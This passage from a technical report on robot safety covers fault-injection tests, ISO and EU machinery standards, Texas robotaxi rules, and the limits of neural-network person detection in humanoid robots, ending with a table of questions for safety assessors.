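| Valid but dangerous commands | Replace the policy with a program that drives at dummies and swings the arm at them | Closest approach to each dummy | The robot stops before touching any of them |
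| Lost power | Disconnect the main battery while the arm is moving a load | Sag of the arm; grip on the load; motion when power returns | Sag of at most 5 cm, no dropped load, no motion before a start command |
| Worst posture | Trigger every type of stop at top speed with the arm extended and holding 15 kg | Stopping time and distance; tipping | At most 0.3 s and 15 cm, with all wheels on the floor |
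| Long hold | Start a hold at the lowest permitted charge and leave the robot alone | Joint drift, motor temperature, remaining charge | The robot lowers its load and cuts the power before it reaches a limit |

The 25 cm and 1.6 seconds follow from the watchdog's time limits, and the 0.3 seconds and 15 cm are the values used to calculate the separation distance. If the robot takes longer to stop than the designer assumed, the team can pass the robot only after increasing that distance.

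Small differences in how the team causes a fault can change the result of a test. Unplugging a camera is an easy test because the images stop arriving. A camera that keeps delivering an old image on time is a much harder test, because a watchdog that checks only arrival times will miss the fault. Similarly, a voltage dip may restart both computers in mid-motion even if the robot handles a complete power loss well.

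The dangerous commands should stay within every joint limit and arrive on time, so that the watchdog does not reject them. One dummy should have its legs outside the scanner's protective zone and its upper body leaning into the arm's path. The warehouse robot would probably fail this test, because its scanner is at shin height.

A humanoid may be harder to stop safely halfway through a step than with an arm extended, even though an extended arm puts the most load on the shoulder. Digit 5, Agility's new humanoid, carries up to 50 pounds and runs for 90 minutes on a charge, according to Claims Journal. A test team should therefore stop it at many points in its stride while it holds 50 pounds, and make it sit down when its battery is nearly empty.

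Measuring one stop per posture isn't enough. Even after ten stops under the same conditions, the next one has a one in eleven chance of being slower than all of them, by the same reasoning as for alarm thresholds. A maker that quotes a worst-case stopping time should therefore say how many stops it measured and how much margin it added.

Published fault-injection results are encouraging but fall well short of the target. The largest test on an arm, 2,000 attempts with frozen cameras by Yu and colleagues, can only show a miss rate below 15 in 10,000. Separate protection contained particular faults in that test, and also in tests by Nesti and colleagues on their rover and by Bansal and colleagues on a simulated driverless car. These tests give little idea of how often the protection fails when several faults occur at once.

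A team should also repeat the tests with the robot's computers as busy as possible, because the kind of delay that crashed the SOTER drone might never occur on an idle computer.

### What the standards require

ISO 13849-1 leaves designers to work out which performance level (PL) each safety function needs, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives default levels for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committees, explains that the previous edition generally required PL d for all safety functions. The new default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop, the kind a scanner triggers. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

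The required grade is lower for the red button than for the scanner because the button is a backup that people seldom press, while the scanner may have to protect someone every day.

The new edition also adds a "normal stop", for example for the end of a shift, which should not accidentally release the load. ISO's listing for Part 1 of *Robotics — Safety requirements* shows a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and separate clauses on monitored standstill and restarting. A buyer can therefore ask for measured stopping distances in a standard form. The standard is voluntary and has applied worldwide since February 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive, so robots built to them count as meeting the legal requirements the standards cover.

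That listing may not help for long, because the EU machinery regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. A maker selling after that date should check whether the standard is also listed under the regulation.

Part 1 excludes mobile platforms and robots used by consumers or in public places. The warehouse robot's base might instead fall under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. According to BSI, the British standards body, that standard also excludes robots that need to balance. The standard for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites. A humanoid in a factory therefore has no safety standard of its own.

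ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which will cover legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which large changes are still possible. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover installing the robots at a site. Until the standard is final, a claim that a robot complies with ISO 25785-1 can mean only that it follows a draft.

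The standards for AI in safety functions are also unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as Digit's person detector; conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI, such as the warehouse robot's fallback; and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

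A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. The scope of its first part again includes both arrangements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which gives worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

Unlike these standards, the EU regulation is law. It puts machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" in a stricter category that requires assessment by an independent body. The wording leaves unclear whether this includes a network that the maker trains and then freezes before sale. Agility will soon need to know, because it plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, according to Claims Journal.

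### What Texas requires of robotaxis

Texas regulates what a driverless car does after a failure more directly, although its rules rely heavily on the companies' own statements. *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a commercial driverless vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if a failure leaves its driving system unable to drive it. The company must also give the state a plan that explains to emergency crews how to reach a support specialist, how to move and tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The specialist must be available whenever the vehicle is operating.

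The rules became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department opened an online complaint process a few days later, as its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) says the rules followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews. By late February, 16 companies had filed plans, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, according to Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

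To get permission, a company signs a statement that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition. The law doesn't require test results, and the department must approve a complete application. The permission never expires. The law sets no time limit for answering an emergency crew, whereas California's new rules allow 30 seconds.

Texas defines a minimal risk condition much as SAE J3016 does, in terms of collision risk alone. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station could meet that definition while blocking a fire engine. In the San Francisco blackout, many cars were waiting for a person's confirmation and hadn't failed, so the Texas requirement might not have applied to them.

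Texas DMV can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but if a vehicle endangers the public, the department must first send a notice and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The suspension then takes effect only after a final decision. The department also says it is unlikely to act unless serious bodily injury has occurred or is likely. Whether blocking an ambulance meets that threshold would depend on the patient's condition. The police can still enforce traffic law in the meantime.

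A Texas authorisation shows only that emergency crews have instructions in case the fallback fails, and that the company has said it works. A city or a passenger therefore can't treat the authorisation as evidence that the fallback works.

### A neural network as the safety function

The warehouse robot's fallback contains no learned parts, so an engineer can check it thoroughly. Digit 5, however, relies on AI to detect the people it should stop or sit down for, so it may not stop if the AI misses someone. Agility Robotics says the detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer.

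The makers have a serious argument, which is that a laser scanner can't tell a worker from a pillar, so a robot that relies on one has to stop for both. A humanoid has to stop while it is still several metres away. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interviewee from a humanoid maker gives the same example, calls safe recognition a hard problem and says "we have solved it".

NVIDIA says the computer, IGX Thor, also has a "safety island", a processor isolated from the main ones, with its own power, clock and connections. The company describes it as capable of SIL 3, a reliability grade roughly equal to PL e. Agility wants AI safety standards to require measured performance, known limits and continued monitoring once a robot is in use.

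The objection is that the learned software is back in the part people have to trust. A reliable computer protects against electrical faults and crashes, but if the network mistakes a crouching worker for a box, it will make the same mistake every time, even on a perfect computer. The version of TR 5469 published as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) says it is hard to explain why functions built with machine learning behave as they do, or to guarantee their performance. It also warns that a model is wrong if its training data leaves out important cases, and that continued improvement undermines earlier testing. Each retrained person detector therefore needs new evidence.

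As with the failure detectors, when a network that can only add stops misses someone, the robot is no less safe than it would be without the network. But if a barrier is removed because a detector works, every miss exposes someone the barrier would have protected.

NVIDIA's own design for loading trailers goes further by letting learned software mute a forklift's onboard safety system, which breaks the rule that such software may request a stop but never disable one. The forklift's onboard sensors often mistake the trailer's walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. To prevent this, cameras in the building monitor the loading area, and a learned system temporarily mutes the onboard safety system if it detects no workers there. Suppose a worker enters the area while the safety system is muted once in 100 hours, and the cameras miss one worker in 1,000. That would be one dangerous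 failure in 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate.

Some sites may already switch off the onboard system inside trailers without checking for people, which would be worse. NVIDIA also includes a monitor that turns the forklift's protection back on if the images become unfamiliar, for example when a light fails or steam covers a camera. NVIDIA says that the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. The monitor is useful for those faults, but it may do nothing for a worker behind a pallet in good light, because the image looks normal.

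Third-party equipment helps only partly, since a hand-held stop control, for example, depends on how quickly the person holding it reacts. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on such a control and on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. Digit 5 should ship in 2027.

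Outside inspection is also valuable, but a buyer has to check what it covers. A laboratory run by NVIDIA is inspecting the safety software and AI components of Agility's Digit robot before a third party certifies the robot. An accreditation body has approved the laboratory, and the head of that body's parent organisation vouches for the laboratory's impartiality in a statement NVIDIA published, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in robots that use its computer. The final certificate matters more, and it should name the version of the person detector that the certifier examined.

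Measurements could settle most of this disagreement. The most important is the share of encounters in which the robot responds too late, counting a late detection as a miss. If a person walks into Digit's path once in 100 hours, the detector can be allowed to miss at most one such encounter in 10,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter an hour, the 65,000 hours that earlier Digits have logged would have been enough if those robots had carried the new sensors and a second system to reveal misses. The test is therefore feasible, and Agility could run it behind barriers before removing them.

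The test encounters also have to resemble those at the buyer's site. Suppose the detector never misses a standing person but misses one crouching person in ten. If people crouch in one encounter in 1,000, it misses one person in 10,000, which exactly meets the target. In a warehouse where people pick from low shelves and crouch in one encounter in ten, it misses one person in 100. The maker should therefore publish separate results for people who are crouching, lying down, partly hidden or carrying something large, and for poor light.

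A monitor that flags unfamiliar images needs its own performance target. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the monitor has to stop the robot in at least 90% of those misses. A high score on images that merely look strange isn't evidence that the monitor can do this.

Neither Agility's account of its safety work nor NVIDIA's description of the system gives a miss rate for detecting people. A demonstration can't provide one. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows ideal conditions, not the rare situations that decide whether a robot is safe. Researchers haven't provided a miss rate either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards get less attention than physical safety and lag behind the technology.

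Until such figures exist, a buyer has good reason to keep the barriers in place and use learned person detection as an additional trigger for stopping the robot.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should ask for a measurement or a test record in answer to each of these questions, since a description of the design can't show that the finished robot works.

| Question | Failure it would expose |
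|---|---|
| How often does the policy need rescuing, and who counted? | A fallback designed for one demand in 100 hours faces one every hour |
| Which sensors, clocks, maps and power supplies do the policy and the fallback share? | One fault disables both |
| What happens if the camera delivers an old image on time? | The robot keeps driving on a scene that no longer exists |
| How late can the fallback start when every computer is busy? | The decision to stop is right, but the brakes act too late |
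| What was the slowest stop, in what posture, with what load, and out of how many? | The separation distance is too short for a loaded or extended arm |
| Does the robot stop for a dummy leaning into the arm's path? | The scanner detects legs but not heads |
| Can any learned component mute, delay or shorten a stop? | A missed person also switches off the protection |
| What still stops the robot if the learned person detector is switched off? | The network is the only protection |
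| How many people did the detector miss, out of how many, and what were they doing? | A good average hides frequent misses of people who are crouching or partly hidden |
| Which software version does the certificate cover? | An update replaces the tested network with an untested one |
| What does the robot do if nobody answers its request for help? | It blocks an exit or an ambulance until its battery runs out |
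| What moves when the power returns? | The arm jumps toward an old target and hits the person who came to help |
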